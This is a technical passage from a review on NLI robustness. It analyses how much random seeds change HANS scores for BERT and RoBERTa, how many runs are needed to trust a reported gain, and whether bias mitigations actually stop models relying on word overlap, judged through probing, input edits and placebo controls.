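McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the initial weights of the classifier on top and the order of the training examples changed. On the MNLI development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also made much the same mistakes. Of the 9,815 examples, all the models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

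HANS has six categories, one for each combination of heuristic and label, and accuracy was fairly stable on five of them. On the sixth, lexical overlap pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong label, the models scored from 5% to 55%. The table shows the five constructions in that category.

| Construction | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
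| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

When HANS first appeared, BERT scored 0% on the swapped pairs, but its scores range from 0% to 66.2% across random seeds. Depending on the seed, someone who trained BERT only once could conclude either that it ignores word order or that it has learned some syntax.

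McCoy and colleagues give a mean and standard deviation for each of the six HANS categories but not for HANS as a whole. The six means average about 57%. The standard deviation of the overall score would be about 2.1 points if the categories varied independently and 3.3 if they all rose and fell together.

### The spread in other models and test sets

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) report overall HANS scores in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*. They trained eight NLI models with ten seeds each on SNLI and MNLI combined, then tested them on three standard sets and twelve challenge sets. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for some of these results, with a test of reasoning about numbers in the last column.

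| Model | MNLI | SNLI-hard | HANS | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.7 ± 0.24 | 81.3 ± 0.40 | 62.3 ± 1.51 | 39.0 ± 3.76 |
| BERT-large | 86.6 ± 0.17 | 82.3 ± 0.40 | 72.4 ± 1.78 | 49.6 ± 4.20 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.6 ± 0.12 | 82.4 ± 0.30 | 72.5 ± 1.02 | 52.8 ± 3.39 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 ± 0.17 | 84.4 ± 0.30 | 75.9 ± 0.99 | 61.3 ± 5.25 |

HANS has three times as many examples as the MNLI development set, so its scores should vary less by chance. After adjusting for size, Zhou and colleagues found that BERT-base's scores varied 11 times as much between seeds on HANS as on MNLI. The largest ratio was 27, for RoBERTa-large on the number test. SNLI-hard is much more stable, so not every challenge set is unstable.

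The scores also varied a lot within a single run. Zhou and colleagues saved each model every 500 steps. Accuracy on MNLI rose smoothly, but accuracy on HANS and the number test went up and down throughout training and could differ widely between neighbouring checkpoints. Scores on these two tests therefore depend on when training stops as well as on the seed.

### Why template sentences make scores unstable

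To explain the difference between test sets, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of accuracy in two. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a model gets example $i$ right and 0 if not. Over training runs with different seeds, the accuracy on $N$ examples has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

The first sum is the per-example variance, which comes from runs giving different answers to the same example. It shrinks as the test set grows, because independent changes cancel out. The second sum is the covariance between examples. It is large when the same runs tend to get many of the same examples right, and adding more examples of the same kind does not reduce it. The table gives the square root of each part for BERT-base, in accuracy points.

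| Test set | Total | Per-example part | Covariance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SNLI-hard | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numbers | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

On HANS, over 99% of the variance is covariance. The reason is probably the templates. Pairs from the same template are nearly identical, so a model that handles one of them is likely to handle the rest. The correlation need not be strong. If each of $m$ pairs has the probability $p$ of a right answer, and any two have the correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of accuracy is

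$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

For the swapped pairs, $p$ is 0.19 and $m$ is 1,000. With no correlation, the standard deviation would be 1.2 points. An average correlation of 0.19 would raise it to the 17 points that McCoy and colleagues measured.

Zhou and colleagues also plotted the correlations between HANS examples in order and saw clear blocks that matched the templates. In addition, they tested BERT on two sets of questions about quantities. The standard deviation was 0.66 on the set taken from real text and 3.47 on the synthetic set, although the synthetic set is six times as large. The synthetic questions were also harder for BERT, so templates may not explain the whole difference.

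### Test-set noise and real differences between models

A spread of scores can arise even if all the models are equally good, because each gets lucky on different test examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to separate this noise from real differences. The variance of the models' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on unlimited new data from the same source, can be estimated by

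$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{N}{N-1}\Bigl(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i)\Bigr)$$

Apart from the factor $N/(N-1)$, which is close to 1, this is the covariance part of Zhou and colleagues' formula.

On ordinary in-distribution tests, most of the spread between seeds is noise. Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers to full convergence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but he estimated that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was only 0.03. When he split the test set in half, the runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so choosing the best-scoring seed on such a test gains almost nothing.

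True accuracy can vary more between training runs under a distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and estimated this variation on several test sets. The standard deviation was 0.03 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet validation images and 0.26 on sketches of the same objects. He leaves open why it was larger on the sketches.

For HANS, subtracting the per-example part leaves a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, almost the whole spread, so the 100 BERT models probably differ in what they learned. Other work supports this. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) blended the weights of two fine-tuned models at a time, in varying proportions. Blending a model that does badly on the lexical overlap pairs with one that does well raised the loss on MNLI. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of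 Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorting McCoy and colleagues' models by whether they can be blended without raising the loss gives nearly the same two groups as sorting them by their score on the lexical overlap pairs. The two groups differ mainly in BERT's later layers.

Jordan's formula assumes that the test examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest. HANS examples are drawn from thirty templates, so applying the formula to HANS estimates how the models would differ on new sentences from the same templates. The models might differ less, or rank in a different order, on a wider range of English syntax.

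### How many seeds a two-point gain needs

Suppose that a researcher trains BERT five times with a mitigation and five times without, and compares the average HANS scores. If both methods have the standard deviation $s$ and $n$ runs each, the standard error of the difference is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With Zhou and colleagues' standard deviation of 1.51 points for BERT-base, the standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is 0.96 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 2.31 standard errors, or 2.2 points, in each direction, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Utama and colleagues' confidence regularisation gained 8.0 points on HANS over five runs, so the interval would run from 5.8 to 10.2 points.

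But the spread differs between laboratories. Wu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.56 for untreated BERT over five runs, which widens the interval to between 4.3 and 11.7 points. This does not necessarily conflict with the standard deviation of 1.51 over ten runs, which is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 1.0 to 2.8 if scores are roughly normal. Planning with the larger value, 2.56, is safer.

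To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% level, each method needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2}{\delta^2} + 1$$

runs. The added 1 is a correction for having to estimate the spread. The table gives the results for three cases. In the last, the mitigation varies more than the baseline, as it did for Z-Aug, the version of Wu and colleagues' data that keeps all of MNLI.

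| Standard deviation on HANS | 95% interval with five seeds each | Seeds per method for 2 points | Seeds per method for 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51 for both | ± 2.2 | 10 | 3 |
| 2.56 for both | ± 3.7 | 27 | 6 |
| 2.56 without, 5.91 with | ± 7.2 | 83 | 15 |

Five seeds, the usual number in this literature, are enough to detect a gain of eight points but not a gain of two. A true gain of two points would reach significance in about 45% of such studies with the smaller standard deviation and in about 20% with the larger. The same limit applies to claims that two methods are equally good. Utama and colleagues' shallow model scored within 1.4 points of the bias-only model built for word overlap, whichever mitigation they used. However, five runs can't rule out a real loss of two or three points.

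### Reporting the best run

The calculation above assumes that a paper reports averages. If it reports the best of $k$ equivalent runs instead, the score is too high by a predictable amount. For independent and roughly normal scores, the best run is on average $c_k$ standard deviations above the mean, where

$$c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $x$. The last two columns give the inflation in HANS points.

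| Runs | Standard deviations above the mean | With s = 1.51 | With s = 2.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

If the best of ten runs were compared with the baseline's average, a mitigation that does nothing would appear to gain two to four points on HANS. On the swapped pairs alone, where the standard deviation is 17 points, it would appear to gain about 26.

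Reporting the best run for both methods still favors the one whose scores vary more between seeds. Wu and colleagues' standard deviations were 5.91 for Z-Aug and 2.56 for the baseline, so taking the best of five runs for each would add 3.9 points to the gain. They avoided this by reporting averages for both.

Jordan's distinction matters here because a lucky run on HANS is probably better on new HANS sentences too, whereas a lucky run on CIFAR-10 is no better than the others on new photographs. Keeping the lucky HANS run is therefore fine if the aim is a good model. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect when they chose each run's checkpoint using 80% of HANS and tested on the other 20%. Accuracy averaged 64.3%, against 61.6% when they chose by MNLI accuracy. But this gain is not evidence for a mitigation, because ordinary training gains just as much from the same search.

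### Which published gains are large enough

The table applies these intervals to gains on HANS and, for comparison, one gain on MNLI-hard. The intervals for Wu and colleagues' averages use the standard deviations they report for each method. The other intervals use a standard deviation of 2.56 for both sides of the comparison.

| Comparison | Runs on each side | Gain | 95% interval | Larger than seed variance? |
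|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, reweighting | 8 | 6.8 | 4.0 to 9.5 | Yes |
| Clark and colleagues, learned mixin | 8 | 1.6 | −1.1 to 4.3 | Not shown |
| Utama and colleagues, confidence regularisation | 5 | 8.0 | 4.3 to 11.7 | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, BERT with Seq-Z | 5 | 13.3 | 8.8 to 17.9 | Yes |
| The same, BERT with Z-Aug | 5 | 8.2 | 1.0 to 15.5 | Yes, narrowly |
| The same, Seq-Z over Z-Aug | 5 | 5.1 | −2.3 to 12.5 | Not shown |
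| The same, RoBERTa-large with Z-Aug | 5 | 2.9 | −0.8 to 6.7 | Not shown |
| The same, product of experts with Z-Aug over the original data | 1 | 5.4 | −1.7 to 12.4 | Not shown |
| The same, BERT with Z-Aug on MNLI-hard | 5 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 3.6 | Yes |

Seed variance does not explain the main gains from reweighting and confidence regularisation. Even if those models had varied as much across seeds as the ones trained on Z-Aug, the intervals for both gains would stay above zero.

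Variation between seeds undermines many of the smaller comparisons between methods. The plain learned mixin may not have helped on HANS, and Seq-Z may be no better there than Z-Aug, although its average is five points higher. Korakakis and Vlachos's minimax training leads tuned debiased focal loss by less than a point, which could easily be chance given these standard deviations. Most rankings of published mitigations by HANS score depend on differences like these.

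Wu and colleagues conclude that their method carries over to larger models partly because RoBERTa-large gained 2.9 points on HANS. That gain alone is too uncertain to support this. RoBERTa-base gives better evidence, since its score rose from 71.2% to 76.2%, and the interval for the gain is about 1.3 to 8.6 points. Wu and colleagues also report a 2.7-point gain for a third model, ALBERT-xxlarge, but they trained it only once on each dataset because of the cost.

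In the last row, the gain on MNLI-hard is only 2.6 points, but it is still larger than the variation between seeds, because the standard deviations are below one point. A fixed rule such as "ignore gains under three points" would therefore be too strict for some test sets and too lenient for others.

### Larger language models

Few measurements of seed variation have been published for larger language models, and the 2025 ones below do not use artifact challenge sets. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that few researchers compare seeds because fine-tuning large models is so expensive. It uses three seeds to study biases in models' decisions. Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the spread, because the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

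*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of standard language tasks. On three of the tasks, the reported variances correspond to standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 points. Some of this variation may be noise from the finite test set, but the variance alone doesn't show how much. The study also tested the popular belief that 42 is a lucky seed and found that no seed was consistently better.

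*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measures how harmful a model's answers are after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Some of that difference may come from random sampling when the model generates its answers. Harmfulness still rose in every run, so one run would have been enough to find the effect but not to measure its size.

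This evidence doesn't show whether current models vary as much on HANS as BERT did. In Zhou and colleagues' results, RoBERTa-large had a smaller spread than BERT-base on HANS but a larger one on the number test, which gives no strong reason to expect size alone to remove the problem. A prompted model has no fine-tuning seed, but its score can still depend on the prompt's wording and on sampling, so a single score has the same weakness.

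### What fine-tuning seeds leave out

McCoy and colleagues started all 100 of their models from the same pretrained BERT, and suspected that repeating the pretraining would make the results vary even more. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, made it possible to check this by pretraining BERT-base 25 times with different seeds and releasing all the models. The original BERT did better than all 25 on the Quora paraphrase task and worse than all 25 on SQuAD, although differences in the training set-up may explain part of this. A mitigation that works on the original BERT might therefore depend on a peculiarity of that model.

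Sellam and colleagues also propose the Multi-Bootstrap, a way to calculate the uncertainty. It randomly draws a new set of pretraining seeds from those available, with repeats allowed, does the same with the test examples, and recalculates the average score. Repeating this many times shows how much the average could vary with other seeds and examples. For HANS, I would draw whole templates instead of single sentences, since sentences from the same template are far from independent.

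A recommended way to test a mitigation is a paired design, which fine-tunes each pretrained model both with and without the mitigation. If a good pretrained model raises both scores, subtracting one from the other removes that shared effect. When the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, a paired design needs half as many seeds as an unpaired one for the same precision.

Using the same fine-tuning seed for both versions is unlikely to have this benefit. Jordan trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks from the same seed but multiplied a single weight in one network by 1.001 at the start. After long training, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. A mitigation changes training far more than that, so a shared seed probably controls for very little.

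Seed variance also doesn't explain why laboratories get such different baselines on HANS. Wu and colleagues' untreated BERT-base scored more than six standard errors below Zhou and colleagues'. Zhou and colleagues added SNLI to the training data, but Clark and colleagues got almost the same score with MNLI alone, so some other detail of the training must matter. Even with Z-Aug, Wu and colleagues' model only scored about as well as the other two groups' models did with no mitigation. Wu and colleagues' comparison within their own code is still fair, but it doesn't show that Z-Aug would add eight points to a stronger baseline.

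A gain can be far larger than seed variance and still have the wrong cause. The gain from reweighting is that large, but running more seeds would not show whether the model had stopped using word overlap or had only become less likely to predict entailment.

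## Does a higher score show that the model stopped using the artifact?

A model can score higher on HANS while still using word overlap, simply by answering entailment less often. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gets 98% of the entailment pairs and 25% of the non-entailment pairs right before a mitigation, and 85% and 53% after it. The average rises from 61.5% to 69%, about as much as reweighting and confidence regularisation gained. But the share of all pairs that the model labels entailment also falls, from 86.5% to 66%.

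Changing answers at random would not raise the average. If the model switched a random fifth of its entailment answers, it would score 78.4% and 40%, and the average would fall to 59.2%. A higher average requires some information about which pairs are not entailed, but the untreated model may already have had it. For instance, it may have been 99% confident of entailment on the entailed pairs and 90% on the others, and answered entailment for both.

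A simple model shows how much this could matter. Assume that the network computes a score for entailment, that the scores have normal distributions with the same spread on the two halves of HANS, and that the network answers entailment above some threshold. If $a_E$ and $a_N$ are the accuracies on the entailment and non-entailment halves, the distance between the two average scores, in standard deviations, is

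$$d = \Phi^{-1}(a_E) + \Phi^{-1}(a_N)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Moving the threshold changes both accuracies but leaves $d$ the same. In the example, $d$ is 1.38 before the mitigation and 1.11 after it, so the mitigated model separates the two kinds of pair less well, although its score is 7.5 points higher. Moving the untreated model's threshold to the best place would have given 75.5% with no new training.

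### Both halves of HANS in mitigated models

For Clark and colleagues' BERT results, the formula gives a separation of 1.5 without mitigation, 1.0 with reweighting and 0.9 with the product of experts. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) reports both halves for three other treatments. The first is ordinary fine-tuning for 20 epochs instead of three. The second fine-tunes the finished model again on "forgettable" examples, the training pairs that a simple bag-of-words model never learns, or learns once and then forgets. The third is a product of experts whose bias-only model is TinyBERT, a very small BERT. The separation in the last column is calculated from the paper's averages over three seeds.

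| Model and training | HANS | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 63.9 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| BERT, 20 epochs | 65.8 | 99.0 | 32.6 | 1.9 |
| BERT, forgettable examples | 73.8 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 1.5 |
| BERT, product of experts | 66.9 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 73.3 | 98.5 | 48.2 | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa, 20 epochs | 73.0 | 97.8 | 48.2 | 2.0 |
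| RoBERTa, forgettable examples | 78.9 | 88.1 | 69.7 | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 77.0 | 79.3 | 71.4 | 1.4 |

Training on forgettable examples adds ten points to BERT's HANS score without improving the separation. These separations are rough, because HANS scores cluster by template and are unlikely to be normal. Near 98%, a one-point change in accuracy also changes $d$ by 0.2 or more. The drop from 1.6 to 1.5 is therefore not meaningful, but the drop to 0.9 is probably real. A better check is to vary the untreated model's threshold and plot its accuracy on one half of HANS against its accuracy on the other. If a mitigated model's result lies on or below that curve, a changed threshold is enough to explain its HANS gain.

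The product of experts did raise BERT's accuracy from 56.9% to 71.6% on WANLI, a set of NLI pairs written by GPT-3 and filtered by crowd workers. Rajaee and colleagues don't split this score by label, so part of the gain could also come from the model predicting entailment less often.

With the best mitigation in *UNMASK*, a weighted product of experts, BERT's entailment accuracy on HANS was 93.5%, and with JTT it was about 85%. These figures follow from the paper's overall and non-entailment scores, because entailment pairs make up half of HANS. They contradict the paper's statement that entailment accuracy stayed above 97% under every mitigation except LEACE, which erases the directions in a model's representation that encode the artifacts. The weighted product of experts was still worthwhile, since non-entailment accuracy rose from 5% to 37% while entailment accuracy fell by six points.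 By the same formula, the separation rose from 0.9 to 1.2.

Reporting only the non-entailment half would be worse than reporting the average. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) point out in *Generalization in NLI* that counting both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment favours that answer. A model that picks one of the three MNLI labels at random scores 67% on the non-entailment half, far above untreated BERT, and 33% on the entailment half.

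The trade-off already seen on PAWS also occurred when Utama and colleagues used their shallow model to reweight the Quora data. The F1 score rose from 17.6 to 69.9 for non-paraphrases but fell from 48.7 to 43.7 for paraphrases.

### The reverse word-overlap artifact

Rajaee and colleagues define overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. HANS contains only pairs with full overlap, and they examined pairs with less. If high overlap suggests entailment, low overlap may suggest non-entailment, and they call reliance on this second cue the reverse word-overlap bias. A model with this bias will wrongly decide that "A couple sits in the grass" does not entail "People are outside", because the sentences have no word in common.

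To measure it, they trained models on MNLI, used all of SNLI as test data and sorted the pairs by overlap. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

| Overlap | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 60 to 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| 40 to 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
| 20 to 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 |
| Above 0 but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 |

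The artifact that HANS targets almost disappears once a single word differs, with the gap between the labels falling from 86 points at full overlap to 10 points just below it. The reverse gap spans a much wider range of overlap and reaches 41 points for BERT and 27 for RoBERTa.

None of the three treatments removed the reverse artifact. They improved accuracy on non-entailment pairs with full overlap, especially the product of experts, but at low overlap the models did about as well as untreated ones, and sometimes worse on entailment pairs. Rajaee and colleagues don't establish why. TinyBERT sees both sentences, so it could have learned the reverse artifact too, in which case the product of experts would have countered it. One likely reason is that the treatments make models less likely to predict entailment in general. That helps on HANS, but on low-overlap entailment pairs the models need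 to predict entailment more often.

The accuracy gap may overstate how much the models use low overlap. Recognising that a couple on the grass are people outdoors takes knowledge of word meanings, so low-overlap entailment pairs may simply be harder. Separating the two explanations would require changing a pair's overlap while keeping its meaning.

### Probing the representations of mitigated models

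Another approach is to look for the artifact inside the model. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, removed the classification layer from trained BERT models and kept the vector that the rest of the network computes for each sentence pair. They then trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from this vector whether the pair has a given property. They probed for three properties:

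- every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise
- the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise
- the hypothesis (or the claim, in fact verification) contains one of 27 negative words, such as "no" or "nobody"

Half of the examples in each probing dataset have the property, so guessing is right half of the time. Because a probe can also memorise, they measured how efficiently it learns. Imagine sending the labels to somebody who has the vectors. The sender transmits them in blocks, and before each block both sides train the probe on the blocks already sent. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ then costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the total for $N$ labels is $L$ bits, the compression is

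$$C = \frac{N \log_2 K}{L}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels. A compression of 1 means that the vectors were no help. For the 18,542 overlap pairs in the MNLI probing data, a compression of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits and one of 4.8 to about 3,900. The table gives the overlap results for models trained on MNLI, averaged over five seeds, with accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs of HANS that are not entailed.

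| Training | Bias-only model | Compression | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | None | 1.9 | n/a |
| Ordinary | None | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | BERT trained on a small sample | 4.6 | 53.2 |
| Product of experts | Overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 |
| Debiased focal loss | Overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 |
| Debiased focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning makes overlap easier to extract, as measured by compression, and mitigation usually makes it easier still. Increasing the strength of debiased focal loss from $\gamma = 1$ to 4 raised the compression further. The change is fairly specific to the artifact, because nine general properties, such as tense and subject number, were about as easy to extract with mitigation as without. However, for overlap on SNLI, confidence regularisation and one version of debiased focal loss lowered the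 compression and still improved the HANS score.

Mendelson and Belinkov also claim that the mitigations that work best expose the artifact most, but the evidence for this is weaker. Across models, the correlation between compression and improvement on the challenge set is positive in six of seven cases (0.29 to 0.76) and negative in the seventh (−0.26). Each case has only six to eight models, and none of the correlations would be significant at the 5% level on its own. For overlap, they also measure improvement on the non-entailment half alone, where a model that is reluctant to answer "entailment" counts as robust.

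These results may not mean that the mitigations failed, because a representation can contain information that the classifier ignores. Suppose a vector has one entry for overlap and another for whether the hypothesis is true, and the classifier gives the first a weight of zero. A probe could extract overlap perfectly, yet overlap would have no effect on the answer. A model may even need to detect overlap to avoid relying on it where it misleads. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that easier extraction is not necessarily bad, and some of their models became easier to probe for negative words without any change in performance on the hard subset of MNLI. But their result rules out the explanation that these mitigations produce their gains by removing the artifact from the representation.

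A causal test would show whether the classifier uses the information. One version erases the artifact from the vectors and checks whether the answers change. LEACE can erase it, but in *UNMASK* this lowered BERT's MNLI score by about 15 points. The erased directions must have carried information the classifier used, which could have been the artifact itself or information about meaning stored in the same directions.

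### Editing the artifact out of the input

The other version changes the input. "A couple sits in the grass" entails both "People are outside" and "A couple sits outside", but the first hypothesis shares no words with the premise and the second shares three of its four. If a model gives the second a higher probability of entailment, overlap is a likely cause. The comparison also distinguishes less reliance on overlap from a general reluctance to answer entailment. If the extra overlap adds 2 to the log-odds of entailment, a mitigation that only makes the model more reluctant lowers the log-odds for both hypotheses by the same amount, so the difference stays at 2. The difference shrinks if the mitigation reduces reliance on overlap.

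The easiest artifact to test for is a planted one, such as the number that Utama and colleagues added to MNLI hypotheses to indicate a label. They could switch the number from the right label to a wrong one without changing the sentence, so only the number could explain a difference in accuracy. Word overlap is harder to test because changing it means rewriting the sentence, which could also affect accuracy.

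*UNMASK* attempts this for natural artifacts. GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the surface pattern while keeping the label, a program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. *UNMASK* measures reliance as the average change in the classifier's probability for the label that the pattern suggests. It counts an artifact as used if the average drop is more than three points and is significant at the 1% level.

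Of ten patterns found in MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Removing high-overlap patterns lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, and removing negative words lowered the probability of contradiction by 8. The tenth pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had the strongest association with a label but did not pass the test. *UNMASK* takes this as a sign that the models don't use it, but the result is better read as inconclusive, because the average fall was 7.4 points, nearly the same as for negative words, and the test had only 27 edited pairs against 421.

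*UNMASK* also reports how much some mitigations reduced this measure for BERT. It includes both the usual version of DFR, which retrains only the last layer, and a version that fine-tunes the whole network.

| Mitigation | Reduction in measured reliance | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 52.4 |
| DFR, last layer only | 62% | No gain |
| DFR, whole network | 62% | 56.8 |
| Product of experts | 52% | 63.8 |

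The HANS scores rank the mitigations differently from the direct measure of reliance. The reduction in reliance from the product of experts had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across three seeds, so the method may not really reduce reliance less than DFR. But last-layer DFR shows that reliance can fall without any benefit. Its MNLI accuracy fell by 3.4 points, and its accuracy on neutral pairs with negation, the hardest group, fell from 62% to 38%. A model that becomes less confident about everything will also react less to any edit, including one that removes the artifact. Dividing the effect of removing the artifact by the effect of an edit that changes the correct label would help correct for this.

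The edits are another source of error. A reviewer found that 45 of 50 edited NLI pairs clearly kept their label, and the doubtful cases were mostly slight drifts towards neutral. If one entailment pair in ten really became neutral and the classifier detected every change, the average probability of entailment would correctly fall by up to ten points, which is most of the measured effect of overlap. *UNMASK* also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so the effect of each one may be smaller than reported.

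An edit can even move predictions in the opposite direction from what the artifact would suggest. Bhargava and colleagues inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced random characters in 30% of the content words of difficult MNLI pairs. This reduces overlap, so a model that relies on overlap should answer entailment less often. But accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailment pairs and fell by 8 to 29 on contradictions. They suggest that the edits destroyed the subtler evidence against entailment but left some overlap. An interventional test therefore needs a control edit of similar size that leaves the artifact alone. *UNMASK* includes a partial check of this kind for sentiment classification, where removing common sentiment words while keeping the label changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average.

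### Running the mitigation without its active ingredient

Tests of reliance describe the finished model, but they don't show which part of a mitigation raised its score. Medicine uses placebos for the equivalent problem. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) applied a similar control to HINT and SCR, two methods that use human annotations to make a VQA model depend on the relevant parts of the image. Both use gradients to measure how sensitive an answer's probability is to each image region. HINT penalises the model when ranking the regions by sensitivity gives a different order from ranking them by importance to people. SCR penalises it when the right answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or when a wrong answer is more sensitive to an important region than the right answer is.

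Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the human importance scores inverted, so that the model had to attend to irrelevant regions, and again with random scores. They also tried a loss that uses no image annotations. It adds a second training target of zero for every possible answer, and they applied it to 1% of the training questions. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP, except in the last column, which is for models trained and tested on VQA v2.

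| Training of BUTD | VQA-CP | Yes/no | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human hints | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random regions | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human hints | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random regions | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.4 |
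| Zero target, no hints | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 |

The full gain of eight or nine points remains when the hints are wrong. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to regularisation. The extra losses lower accuracy on the VQA-CP training questions from 84% to between 70% and 78%, which weakens the model's tendency to answer "no". This raises the test score because "yes" is the more common answer in the test set. Inverting answers raises VQA-CP scores through a stronger form of the same effect.

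However, human and random hints differ slightly when the scores are split by question type. SCR scores 48.0% on "other" questions with human hints and 45.1% with random ones, while random hints do better on yes/no questions. The right hints may have had some value, but the zero target reaches 47.8% on "other" questions without any hints. The models trained with human hints were also somewhat better at using the relevant regions. Even so, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant in 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's.

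This is strong evidence about why these two methods gained on VQA-CP, but weaker evidence about visual grounding in general. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such methods have been trained and tested on poor data, in which the model's image features lack the relevant information for many questions. In GQA, the usual way of matching annotations to detected objects marks an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by content marks 2.6. If the real hints are partly wrong, comparing them with random hints will understate how much good hints could help.

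The same control would work for the text mitigations. For reweighting, you could shuffle the bias-only model's weights among training examples with the same label. An overlap classifier is confident mainly about entailment, so its weights also reduce the total influence of entailment examples, which alone could make the model less likely to predict entailment. Shuffling within each label keeps that effect but breaks the link between weight and overlap. If ordinary training scored 62% on HANS, shuffled weights 66% and real weights 69%, three of the seven points gained would come from identifying the right examples. For added counterexamples, the control would be the same number of new pairs in which overlap gives the right answer as often as it does in MNLI.

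Rajaee and colleagues ran a control of this type on the 66,000 forgettable examples. In one run they removed all non-entailment pairs with full overlap, and in another all those with more than 80% overlap. The gain on HANS hardly changed in either run. The method's success is usually attributed to the many counterexamples to the overlap rule in this set, but their presence in the second round of training doesn't explain the gain. They could still matter in the first round, when the model trained on all of MNLI.

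A placebo run also needs the same code and amount of training as the real run. Bhargava and colleagues found published HANS scores between 50.0% and 62.5% for ordinary BERT-base, but their own implementation, without any mitigation, averaged 69% over 16 runs of four epochs.

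## What happens to the artifacts that were not targeted?

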